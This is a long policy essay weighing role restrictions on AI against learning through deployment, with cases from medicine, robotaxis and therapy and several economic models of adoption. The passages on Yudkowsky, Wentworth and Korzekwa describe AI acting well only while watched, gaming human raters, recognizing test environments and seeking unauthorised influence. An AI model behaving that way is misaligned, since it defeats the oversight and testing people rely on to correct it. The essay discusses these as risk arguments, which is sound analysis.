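Developers of language models can widen access in the same way, and OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. It announced the model in February but withheld the full version, citing the danger of misuse, and gave some news outlets limited access to a demo. It then released successively larger versions, ending with the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many academic researchers had said from the start that the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

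OpenAI now attributes that caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, says none of the caution rested on that belief (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which he considers to have already been iterative deployment. He worried about the burden of proof that the new account implied, in which people treat concerns as alarmist and a company keeps shipping unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

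If Brundage is right, those who want to learn through use and those who want to learn in stages can both cite GPT-2 as support. They would disagree mainly about what to do when there is little evidence, which Brundage sees as a reason to release in smaller steps. He can't show that the smaller steps prevented any harm, though, because finding no misuse during a staged release could mean either that the caution worked or that there was little risk to begin with.

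Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He doubted that OpenAI's models would always be so similar. Staged release partly avoids this problem. If a developer gives a model to a hundred people and then to ten thousand, it can learn from the first group about the same system the second will use, even if that system differs greatly from its predecessor. GPT-2's staged release had only part of this advantage, because each stage also introduced a larger model.

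Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, gave the general public no access to Claude Mythos. The model was unusually good at finding security holes in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected technology companies and other organizations that could find and fix holes in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them decades old. The public still had no access in late June, which is the gap between internal and public use that the AI Futures Project's post complained about.

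Most of what Glasswing revealed was about other people's software. Those findings make an eventual release of Mythos less dangerous, because nobody can exploit the holes that partners close, but this is different from finding and repairing faults in Mythos itself. The partners had every reason to use the model responsibly, so their experience is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could get it to do.

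### Selected firms, scarce places and well-behaved testers

Glasswing's partners are an extreme case of a general problem, which is that the few companies in an early trial may not be typical. Companies volunteer for sandboxes, and a careless company may prefer to avoid a regulator's attention. Doctronic approached Utah with its own proposal, and the contract uses an amended version of the safety protocol that Doctronic wrote. The company also chose its regulator, and Oskowitz said that one attraction was that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox". Good results from such a company may not hold for companies that enter the business later.

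This matters less while the restriction lasts. If only companies in the sandbox may renew prescriptions by AI, careless companies outside it aren't treating anybody. It becomes a problem when the state uses the pilot to justify a general permission. Utah could reduce the problem by making each new entrant go through the same phases, much as every new doctor has to qualify. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for licensing medical AI along these lines.

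That remedy makes another problem worse, because sandboxes have few places. The British regulator received 146 applications for its first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. Utah's slides include a request for the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and doctors there were still reading every Doctronic decision about six months after launch. Regulators could add staff, or allow more testing outside sandboxes under standard conditions, as the EU does. Either would take time, and developers waiting for a place learn no more than they would under a ban.

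Patients who sign up to have a chatbot renew their pills have agreed to take part and can prove their identity online. They may be more comfortable with technology than the average patient, and may describe their symptoms more carefully. A regulator can partly correct for this by recruiting people who would not have volunteered and by paying others to misuse the chatbot. Utah's outside attackers found weaknesses even though no one had reported a serious incident among ordinary patients. But hired attackers have limited time and try only what occurs to them. A confused patient who photographs a spouse's pill bottle, or someone who works out over several months which answers get a refill approved, may appear only after more people have access.

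## The case for restriction even where it costs some learning

Someone can support a ban while accepting that use makes AI safer and that the ban will leave a system less reliable when it enters a role. Smaller trials don't help if even one failure would be unacceptable, or if the harm appears too late to undo easily. Other objections have little to do with the size of the trial. The people in it may never have agreed to take part, and some harms occur even when the system works perfectly. These worries call for different rules, and the most alarming of them gives the least support to a law like Illinois's.

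### When one failure is too many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most extreme version of the case in *AGI Ruin*, an essay first posted in 2022. He expects that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone, and very likely would unless its developers gave it the right goals, a problem researchers call alignment. He accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, whose mistakes people survive. But nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, so developers have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would solve the problem, working out within a hundred years which ideas were right.

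Developers could still learn enough from weaker systems if the lessons carried over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky doubts that they will, because developers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless and then rely on it where they aren't. Some problems may first appear in systems capable enough to be dangerous. A weak system has no real chance of overpowering its operators, so its good behavior is poor evidence of what it would do if it had one. A more capable system might also work out that it should behave well while people are watching. Provoking such problems early in the laboratory would help only if developers foresaw all the dangerous ones and found fixes that still worked in a stronger system.

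John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes more ordinary ways for trial and error to fail. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, but they can't fix problems they don't notice. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also make the software fail silently, and customers are no better off.

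He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This discourages the mistakes that raters notice and favors the ones they miss. If he is right, relying on feedback from users to make a system safe can make it look safer than it is.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets a design that works and shares it with the world. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb, and people could run any number of the generators without a problem and still not think to ask.

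Defenders of gradual release reply that developers can raise the stakes slowly, giving a system a little more unsupervised work at a time. If failures also grow gradually, the small ones will give developers warning of the large ones. This is surely safer than giving an untested system high-stakes work immediately, but it may still be too dangerous. Gradual release also protects better against accidents than against a system that is looking for a chance to do harm, since such a system may need only one.

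A good record of repairs doesn't settle the matter either. A contributor to the online discussion *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* pointed out that a team that noticed problems A, B and C and then fixed them has let three problems occur, which makes it less likely that the team will prevent problem D. A record of preventing problems while the stakes were low would be much better evidence. Waymo's trouble with police stops and school buses emerged only on the road, though problems that its engineers prevented would never have made the news. Learning this way may be tolerable for cars, because a single crash kills at most a handful of people and a fault shared by the whole fleet would normally cause some crashes before it caused thousands.

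The possibility of a failure that humanity would not survive is a weak reason to keep today's AI systems from driving taxis or providing therapy, because doing those jobs badly could not cause such a failure. It is a much better reason to keep AI away from the controls of a nuclear arsenal.

Even there, a rule about roles helps only if the system stays in its role. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, points out that product regulators prevent harm by letting only tested products into the world, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that it will seek influence nobody gave it. It might do so during development, before any rule on deployment applied. Testing is also unreliable. Korzekwa cites a simulation of evolution in which a researcher tried to weed out digital creatures that reproduced too fast. The creatures passed the test by evolving to recognize the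 test environment and stop reproducing there.

Anyone whom Yudkowsky persuades therefore has more reason to restrict building very capable systems than to restrict the jobs AI does. Yudkowsky thinks restraint by the leading developers would only buy time, because others would catch up unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Joe Carlsmith, is more hopeful. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI development if safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". He illustrates the incentives with invented numbers, in which a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither races. If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too. But if the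 rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back may suit both.

Restriction also harms people. Carlsmith counts delayed benefits among the drawbacks of restraint, along with the danger that international controls would concentrate power. If RAND is right, role restrictions that delayed safer self-driving cars would leave many people to die in ordinary crashes. Even a small chance of a failure that would kill everyone can outweigh many such deaths. But if the failure would kill only a few people, supporters of a ban have to show that the ban prevents more harm than it causes, including the loss of what the system would have learned from use.

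### Too late to turn back

Trial and error can fail even when the harm is not enormous. Wentworth's historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned people. Only a large test lasting decades would have exposed the problem, and the world in effect ran that test. Even then, whether the harm was recognized depended on who studied it. Genus and Stirling mention in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that the findings of the leading authority on lead in the 1930s resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

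The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem of controlling new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, society has come to depend on the technology, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment, so "control has become costly and slow".

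Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Technologies that take years to build, need a lot of capital and rely on specialized infrastructure tend to be the hardest to correct. Forecasts can deepen dependence on them. In one of his examples, energy planners build extra supply because they expect demand to grow, and demand then grows because consumers adjust to the extra supply.

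The same could happen with therapy. Suppose Illinois had allowed AI therapists, and its universities, expecting software to take over most of the work, had trained far fewer people. Ten years later, researchers discover that the software leaves clients less able to cope on their own. The state could ban the software quickly, but training enough therapists to replace it would take years. Utah's prescription pilot would be easier to reverse. If the state ended it, patients could go back to the doctors who renewed their prescriptions before.

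However, Collingridge's dilemma doesn't favor restriction by itself. The early ignorance that makes a technology hard to control also prevents anyone from being sure that a ban is wise. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this ignorance partly to the fact that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy and scale it. The case for learning through use rests mainly on the same premise.

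According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge himself wanted people to proceed in small steps, avoid decisions that they couldn't take that way, keep several technical options open and go on scrutinizing technologies already in use. He did not prescribe prohibition, and his position is close to those of Wildavsky and the supporters of sandboxes. By his reasoning, a ban makes most sense where adoption would be hard to reverse, a condition that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have built into a formal model. In therapy, a milder rule than a ban might be enough, such as requiring clinics to keep enough human therapists to take over from the AI.

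Exclusion can also become entrenched. New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule is older than driverless cars and still keeps robotaxi services out. Drivers have an interest in keeping such rules, and labor groups in Massachusetts helped stop a change that would have legalized driverless rides. The people who would have benefited are harder to organize, since nobody knows which pedestrians a safer car would have spared.

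Still, a ban is easier to undo than the loss of a generation of therapists. A legislature can repeal a ban with one vote, and by then developers may well have improved the software elsewhere. This favors restriction, but a majority for repeal may never form. A ban meant to keep options open should therefore have an expiry date, which Illinois's lacks.

### People who never agreed to take part

Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge didn't explain how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence over decisions about it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a partial answer in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. By this definition, introducing such a technology into society is an experiment,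 even if no one describes it as one.

Medical researchers need informed consent from their subjects, but van de Poel argues that this rule works poorly for technology. Even identifying everyone whom a new technology might harm is hard. If all of them had to agree, a single person could block something with enormous benefits. And nobody can inform people about risks that are still unknown.

Van de Poel therefore started from three codes of research ethics, including the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments on human beings. He sorted their rules under broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy, and worked out 16 equivalent conditions for technology. Five of them show how the problem of consent differs between two of the cases already described.

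| Condition | Utah's prescription pilot | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment grows deliberately | It has three phases, with less checking in each | Companies begin in selected cities |
| Those exposed know about it | Patients sign up | Passengers know, but others on the road may not |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | A state office approved it, and the medical board complained that it found out afterwards | This varies from place to place |
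| Those exposed can withdraw | A patient can ask for a doctor | A passenger can take another cab, but a pedestrian can hardly avoid the streets |
| Harm is reversible, or someone compensates for it | Many mistakes are correctable, but a bad reaction could do lasting damage | Insurance can pay for a death but not reverse it |

Each of van de Poel's conditions holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the conditions as they gain experience. He presents gradual introduction, with monitoring, as an alternative to trying to predict everything in advance. But his first condition is that people exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks before exposing society to them. That counts heavily against open release where shadow mode or a small pilot could have answered the question.

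Consent is often easy to build into a pilot, as Utah's program and the EU's testing rules show. This largely answers the objection when the user is the one at risk. Therapy is a harder case, because a person in crisis may not be able to weigh up an experimental treatment. But van de Poel would let vulnerable people take part if they had extra protection or particularly stood to benefit. Illinois bars even trials whose participants understand the risks and want to join.

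Excluding people also overrides their choices. The Helsinki Declaration, one of van de Poel's three codes, allows access to an unproven but promising treatment when no effective one is available. Van de Poel didn't turn this into a condition for technology, but it fits someone who cannot find a therapist fairly well.

It is impossible to ask everyone on a public street for consent, so the decision has to be collective. A city council that votes on whether to admit driverless cars gives or refuses consent on behalf of pedestrians. It can refuse without first proving the cars dangerous, just as a patient can stay out of a drug trial without giving a reason. This may be the best defense of a rule like the one Minneapolis nearly adopted, and it holds even if the rule slows safety learning, because a right to refuse would mean little if people lost it whenever the experiment was useful. Van de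 Poel worries that collective approval could let a majority demand unacceptable sacrifices from individuals. A collective refusal can also do this, for example to a blind resident who has no other easy way to get around.

### When nothing goes wrong

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that better reliability would not remove. People influence the economy and the state by voting, by choosing what to buy, and by doing work that employers and governments need. As AI takes over that work, those in charge have less reason to look after everyone else. AI-made material may come to dominate culture, and a government that runs largely on AI may be efficient but increasingly unresponsive to its citizens. All of this can happen even if each AI system pursues the goals its owner gave it.

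In Massachusetts, for example, labor groups had some power over the rules for driverless cars partly because people still drive for a living. If software did all the driving, there would be no drivers left to organize.

Safety learning doesn't prevent the harm that comes from AI replacing people, and it may make that harm worse. People don't file failure reports when a system works as intended, and each improvement in reliability gives employers another reason to replace workers. Someone who fears this outcome therefore has little reason to regret the learning that a restriction prevents. Waiting to see what happens is also risky, because the people who might want to reverse the process lose power as it continues.

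Even so, Kulveit and colleagues have little confidence in limits on AI's roles and see them mostly as stopgaps. Such limits sacrifice some of the value that AI could produce, so companies and countries have a motive to get around them.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like theirs include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible in light of history. He expects protest, conflict and reversals, some of them provoked by the expectation of powerful AI alone. Recent events fit this fairly well, since some states banned AI therapy chatbots while human therapists were still practising. Jedlička's objection makes gradual disempowerment seem less likely, but it is no argument against role restrictions, because these laws are one form of the public resistance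 that might prevent it.

A more direct reply is that slow social effects may be visible only when AI is in use. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, and a complete ban would leave them nothing to measure. A sandbox wouldn't help much, because a year of letting an AI renew prescriptions for a few hundred patients can't show what happens to the medical profession over twenty years.

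A restriction can contribute to this kind of learning, though, as long as other places don't adopt it too. Van de Poel mentions American experiments with income support between 1968 and 1982 that used control groups to isolate the effects of a policy. States that keep AI out of therapy could serve as a rough control group for states that let it in. Researchers could compare how many therapists each state trains, how many people get help, and how much say patients and staff have in how clinics operate. The comparison would be messy, because the states differ in other ways and their residents can confide in the same general-purpose chatbots at home. It would also have to begin soon, because the control group disappears once every state has let AI in.

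## Whether safety knowledge requires use, and whether adoption can be undone

States that keep AI out of therapy could learn from states that allow it, but only because people there use it. Economists who model how fast society should adopt a risky technology must first assume whether its dangers can be discovered without use, and their assumptions differ. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, both at MIT, assume that the danger becomes clear over time even if no one adopts the technology, and they recommend adopting it slowly. Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto assumes that only adoption reveals the danger, which often favors adopting it quickly. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles assume that a sample of users can reveal it, and they recommend a trial when the risk looks too high for immediate release.

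These models are useful because they show what someone has to believe about learning in order to support a given policy, but they contain no data on how AI systems fail.

### Waiting for news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster arrives at a random date, and from then on every sector still using the new technology suffers damage. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot.

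Each year without a disaster makes harm look less likely. In a numerical example in the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of harm at 20% and assume that if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance of harm then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain this year exceeds its expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That expected loss is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times what it would lose if it couldn't. At first only sectors where the damage would be mild should switch, and the rest follow as confidence grows. The example assumes that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the new technology would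 be unable to switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. When the gains are growing quickly, a delay of a few years also gives up little compared with what comes later.

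Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay requires both a risk of harm from the new technology and a chance that some sectors could not switch back to the old one. If every sector could switch back, the expected harm would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

They say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, though they add that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. Taken literally, this means everyone could learn from a disaster while nobody was using the technology. The assumption makes more sense for a single city or state. New York can keep robotaxis out and still learn from what happens in San Francisco, though it can't control how quickly it learns. If every city kept them out, there would be no deployment to learn from.

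The model also supports something close to a role restriction. Private companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt too early, and the most dangerous sectors may even adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by leaving low-damage sectors unrestricted and barring the others from using the technology until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no testing. Illinois's therapy law is similar but has no end date.

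### When only use reveals harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, asks much the same question but makes learning depend on use. He divides time into two periods and uses five quantities:

- x is the rate of adoption in the first period, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
- b is the benefit from each unit of adoption.
- d is the damage from each unit if the technology is harmful. It is larger than b, so nobody would knowingly keep using a harmful technology.
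- µ is the prior, meaning the probability of harm as judged before any use.
- δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the second period counts relative to the first.

On average, first-period adoption is worth x(b − µd). If nobody could learn anything, a regulator should adopt fully when µ is below b/d and not at all when it is above. Gans calls the regulator optimistic in the first case and pessimistic in the second.

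Now suppose that if the technology is harmful, use reveals the harm with probability x. A quiet first period can happen in two ways. Either the technology is safe, which has probability 1 − µ, or it is harmful and nobody noticed, which has probability µ(1 − x). These add up to 1 − µx, so by Bayes's rule the probability of harm after a quiet period is:

µ′ = µ(1 − x) / (1 − µx)

If µ starts at 0.26 and adoption is at half its maximum, a quiet period lowers µ to about 0.15. Without adoption, µ stays at 0.26 however long the regulator waits.

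**If adoption is reversible,** the regulator can drop the technology once it proves harmful. Full adoption settles the question. The first period is worth b − µd on average, and the second is worth b if the technology is safe and nothing if it isn't, because the regulator has withdrawn it. The total is b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b, which is positive when:

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

This cut-off is higher than b/d, so a moderately pessimistic regulator should adopt fully to find out, even though they expect to lose in the first period.

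Partial adoption is never best here. A pessimist expects a small first step to do more harm than good, and if nothing went wrong, that would be too little evidence to change anyone's mind. Once adoption is large enough for an uneventful result to be persuasive, each extra unit adds the same amount to the total value, so if any adoption is worthwhile, full adoption is.

**If adoption is irreversible,** whatever the regulator adopts in the first period stays in use during the second, even if it turns out to be harmful. Assuming that the regulator would go on to full adoption after a quiet first period, the total is:

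(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The x(1 − x) at the end is the value of learning. More adoption makes it likelier that someone discovers the harm, but leaves less of the economy to protect from it. At full adoption the regulator is certain to learn the truth and can do nothing about it. The total is largest when:

x = (b − µd + δµ(d − b)) / (2δµ(d − b))

Full adoption is best if this is 1 or more, which happens when µ is at most b / ((1 + δ)d − δb). The regulator should adopt nothing if even the best x gives a negative total.

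For example, let b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, the threshold between full adoption and none is µ = 0.25. With reversible adoption, it rises to about 0.39. With irreversible adoption, the regulator should adopt fully if µ is below about 0.15, partially if it is between about 0.15 and 0.29, and not at all if it is higher.

| Prior probability of harm (µ) | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
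|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Full adoption | Full adoption | About 69% |
| 0.26 | None | Full adoption | About 47% |
| 0.35 | None | Full adoption | None |

These results follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, but some of the draft's formulas do not. In the cut-off for reversible adoption, the draft has d − δb instead of d + δb, which would raise the cut-off from 0.39 to 0.61. Its formula for partial adoption would give 94% instead of 69% at µ = 0.20, and it puts the point for giving up on irreversible adoption at 0.33 instead of 0.29. These errors do not change the direction of his conclusions.

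Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm can be discovered without adoption, which Gans calls "lab learning." He compares this with learning by doing, in which only adoption reveals harm. His four results describe how first-period adoption differs with and without the chance to learn.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
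| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Two of these entries need qualifying. An optimist who can reverse adoption would adopt fully anyway, so "faster" means only that each unit of adoption is worth more. A pessimist adopts faster only up to the cut-offs, and at µ = 0.35 irreversible adoption is still a bad bet.

The bottom right entry shows how much the best level of adoption depends on where safety knowledge comes from. If only use can expose the harm, the optimist with µ = 0.20 who can't reverse adoption should adopt 69%. If a laboratory has a 50% chance of exposing any harm during the first period, the same regulator should wait and adopt nothing, even though the danger and the irreversibility are the same.

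### What a laboratory can find

Gans thinks learning in the lab works when conditions there resemble real use, as they do fairly well for drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. Generative AI in schools may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but it may also give them new ways to learn, and a short trial may not show which effect is larger. A social media algorithm can look harmless at first but change how people behave once it is widespread.

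*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a pause without saying what research should happen in the meantime.

But the examples in the summary are misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. These are mostly effects on society, which are the hardest kind to study in a laboratory. By contrast, engineers can at least use a test track to look for a fault that makes a car drive past a stopped school bus. Gans gives good reasons to think that some safety knowledge requires use, but doesn't show that most of it does.

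He also assumes that full adoption is certain to reveal harm within one period, though he notes that acceleration can still be right when the chance is lower, as long as use resolves enough uncertainty to change the decision. In his example, at µ = 0.26, full reversible adoption is worthwhile if use has at least an 11% chance of exposing the harm in time. At µ = 0.35, it needs about an 80% chance. So a mildly pessimistic regulator can justify adoption even if use is unlikely to expose the harm, but a more pessimistic one can justify it only if use is very likely to. For a harm that takes decades to appear, as with leaded gasoline, the chance of detecting it in the first few years may be close to zero, in which case use would do the damage before anyone detected it.

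### When a sample is enough

In Gans's model, a trial with 1% of full adoption has a 1% chance of revealing harm, so there is no reason to run small pilots. Even when adoption is irreversible and caution is worthwhile, first-period adoption in the example is either zero or at least 41%. That minimum depends only on δ, not on the benefit or the damage. Yet in his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His model can't justify that advice unless a small group of users is more likely to reveal harm than its share of full adoption implies.

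Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that it does. In their model the probability that a trial yields information is:

π = (users / κ)^α

Here κ is the smallest number of users certain to yield information, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how much a small trial reveals. The lower α is, the more the first few users contribute. Setting α to 1 gives a proportional rule like Gans's.

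| Size of trial, as a share of κ | Proportional rule (α = 1) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 79% |

The regulator first decides whether to release the system to everyone or require a test. It allows full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to users and everyone else. Otherwise, it allows a test whose size depends on how valuable the information would be and how much harm each additional user is likely to cause. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. If the test reveals nothing, the regulator still has its original doubts and keeps the system off the market.

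In Gans's example, suppose that µ = 0.35, adoption is reversible, and a test either settles the question or reveals nothing. Under the proportional rule, the regulator should still release the system to everyone. If κ is the whole population, the best test includes about 53% of people when α = 0.5 and 12% when α = 0.1. If 1% of the population is enough for certainty, the best test is a pilot with exactly 1%. The case for a pilot over open release depends heavily on κ and α, and Guerreiro and colleagues estimate neither for any real AI system.

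Their rule is less cautious than most supporters of staged release would like. A system whose expected benefit only slightly exceeds its expected harm goes to everyone without a pilot, because the regulator can still withdraw it later and full release also provides information. By this reasoning, if Utah's officials already thought AI prescription renewals were beneficial on balance, they did not need to start with 250 patients.

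The model by Guerreiro and colleagues is of little use when release is irreversible. It gives the second period no weight in that case, so information has no value and the regulator either allows the system or forbids it. This seems too simple. If only the participants in a pilot are unable to go back, what the pilot reveals can still protect everyone else. Gans treats this case better, since his model lets a regulator allow partial adoption even when it is irreversible.

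They also assume that short-run harm equals long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so a short test can be noisy but not biased. That is reasonable for a chatbot that misses drug interactions, because it will miss them about as often in its first month as in its tenth year. It is a poor assumption for a chatbot that gradually leaves people less able to cope alone. A short test would underestimate that harm almost every time, and adding more users would not correct the error.

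### Why not just make developers pay?

Economists usually prefer to tax a harm than to cap an activity, because a company that pays for the damage has a reason to avoid it. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that this fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. A developer who is sure that a system is safe expects to owe nothing, and releases it. The regulator could instead charge for expected damage in advance, but setting the right charge requires knowing what the developer believes. Developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. A cap on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. It also works when a company's liability is limited, whereas a bill for damage has no effect beyond what the company can pay.

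Developers in the model run tests voluntarily, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real case. However, an unregulated developer includes too many people in its tests and then releases some systems that the regulator would withdraw. The gap between the developer's choices and the regulator's widens if users don't notice that a system is harming them, because they keep paying full price and demand doesn't fall. A companion chatbot that people enjoy and come to depend on could cause this kind of unnoticed harm.

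Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, favors payment more. Using a model with two competing lines of technology, he finds that liability after the fact often does better than restrictions beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with this approach to hidden differences in belief, which they include in their model and he does not. Developers and regulators disagree about AI risk, and neither can easily check what the other thinks, so the assumption Guerreiro and colleagues make seems closer to the truth.

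### A limit that moves

A regulator may not know how quickly a developer can learn about a technology's dangers, or whether it can learn about them at all before something goes wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule whose worst possible outcome under that uncertainty is least bad. In their model, a developer learns about a technology's dangers while expanding it and decides at each point whether to continue. The regulator is more cautious than the developer and can't see what the developer has learned.

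The best rule is a kind of sandbox. The developer may pay a fixed fee to enter but faces no extra charge for each further step, up to a hard limit. Without extra charges, the developer stays responsive to bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop on its own, the more cautious regulator would have wanted it to stop too. The hard limit guards against cases where the developer is just optimistic enough to continue but the regulator, knowing the same facts, would want it to stop.

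If a technology's harms are rare and extreme, a long period without any will give the developer this kind of optimism even if the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman treat a period without harm as good news, as does Gans, and on average it is. But Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, a regulator who relies on the developer's confidence can end up with arbitrarily bad results in the worst case.

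A regulator who also learns should raise the limit as the evidence improves and lower it as the evidence gets worse. In the November 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo add that this adaptive sandbox outperforms the other robust rules they consider, and that it is the only robust rule that works without the regulator committing to it in advance. That is a practical advantage, since legislatures and agencies often change their policies.

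The limit depends on the regulator's own belief, so the regulator needs its own sources of information. Utah's phased pilot with Doctronic is close to what the theory recommends, since officials decide when to raise the limit on patients. But Doctronic supplies the monthly figures. If the state raised the limit mainly because the company's reports were reassuring, it would lose much of the protection. The independent review that Utah later arranged is therefore more important in this model than it might appear.

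A limit chosen for its worst-case guarantee can delay a safe technology. Even if the developer has good evidence that the technology is safe, the limit holds it back until the regulator has that evidence too. People who think such delays kill more people than hasty releases do will consider this a serious drawback.

### What it takes to go back

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about learning, but they all agree that the case for caution is much stronger when adoption can't be undone. Neither paper explains what makes adoption irreversible. Gans treats irreversibility as all or nothing, while Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector some probability of being unable to reverse adoption. Their example is a school system that can't get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm students' learning.

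*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Workers build expertise by doing their jobs, and AI learns from data on their work. Using AI makes workers more productive now but may slow the growth of their skills, which also makes the data worse for everyone. In Cai's model, the economy can settle into a state where some workers remain highly skilled and others depend entirely on AI. If the AI were then withdrawn, the dependent workers could not do the work well. This resembles the entrenchment Collingridge described, and here going back is slow because workers have lost skill.

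In Gans's model, reversing adoption prevents further damage but does not undo the damage from the first period. A robotaxi service can be fully reversible in this sense because a city can order the cars off the road overnight, even though any deaths they caused are permanent. Someone who says that some harms are too hard to undo may be worried about individual deaths or about losing the ability to reverse adoption. Gans's answer to the first worry is to count the deaths in d and compare them with the benefits. For the second, the irreversible version of his model applies, and full adoption may be a mistake even for an optimist.

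Whether humans can return to a role also depends on how much of it AI has taken over and for how long. A state where software handled 5% of therapy for two years would still have nearly all of its therapists, but a state where it handled 80% for fifteen years would not. None of the main models includes either factor. In Gans's irreversible case, the first 5% of adoption is as permanent as the last 5%.

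This omission makes small trials look worse than they are. If early adoption is easy to reverse and only later adoption locks a society in, a regulator can learn from early use at little risk. For therapy, that favors capping the share of clients whom AI may treat over banning it. For driverless taxis, it favors fairly wide use, at least until the supply of human drivers starts to shrink. But a cap still requires someone willing to enforce it once the service is popular, while in these models regulators can withdraw a harmful technology without resistance from its users or makers.

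### Repair, catastrophe and other people's losses

In all three main models, the only response to a discovered harm is to use less of the technology. The models leave out repairs, which is a large gap because developers who find a fault in a driverless car or a chatbot usually change the software rather than abandon it.

Adding repair to Gans's model makes learning more valuable. Suppose the developer removes a harm at no cost as soon as use reveals it, so that the second period is worth b whether or not the technology was harmful at first. Full adoption is then worth b − µd + δb, and the cut-off in the example rises from 0.39 to about 0.48. Reversibility also stops mattering, since there is no reason to withdraw a system that works. A software fault that one update can remove from every car fits this assumption fairly well, but the loss of a profession's skills doesn't, because no update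 restores them.

Gans discusses two related policies. One is to prepare for harm in advance, for example by investing in cybersecurity or support for displaced workers. This lowers d, and in the reversible case it also lowers the value of learning quickly, because there is less harm to avoid. The other is to fund a variety of AI designs, so that a regulator can switch to a safer one if the dominant design proves harmful.

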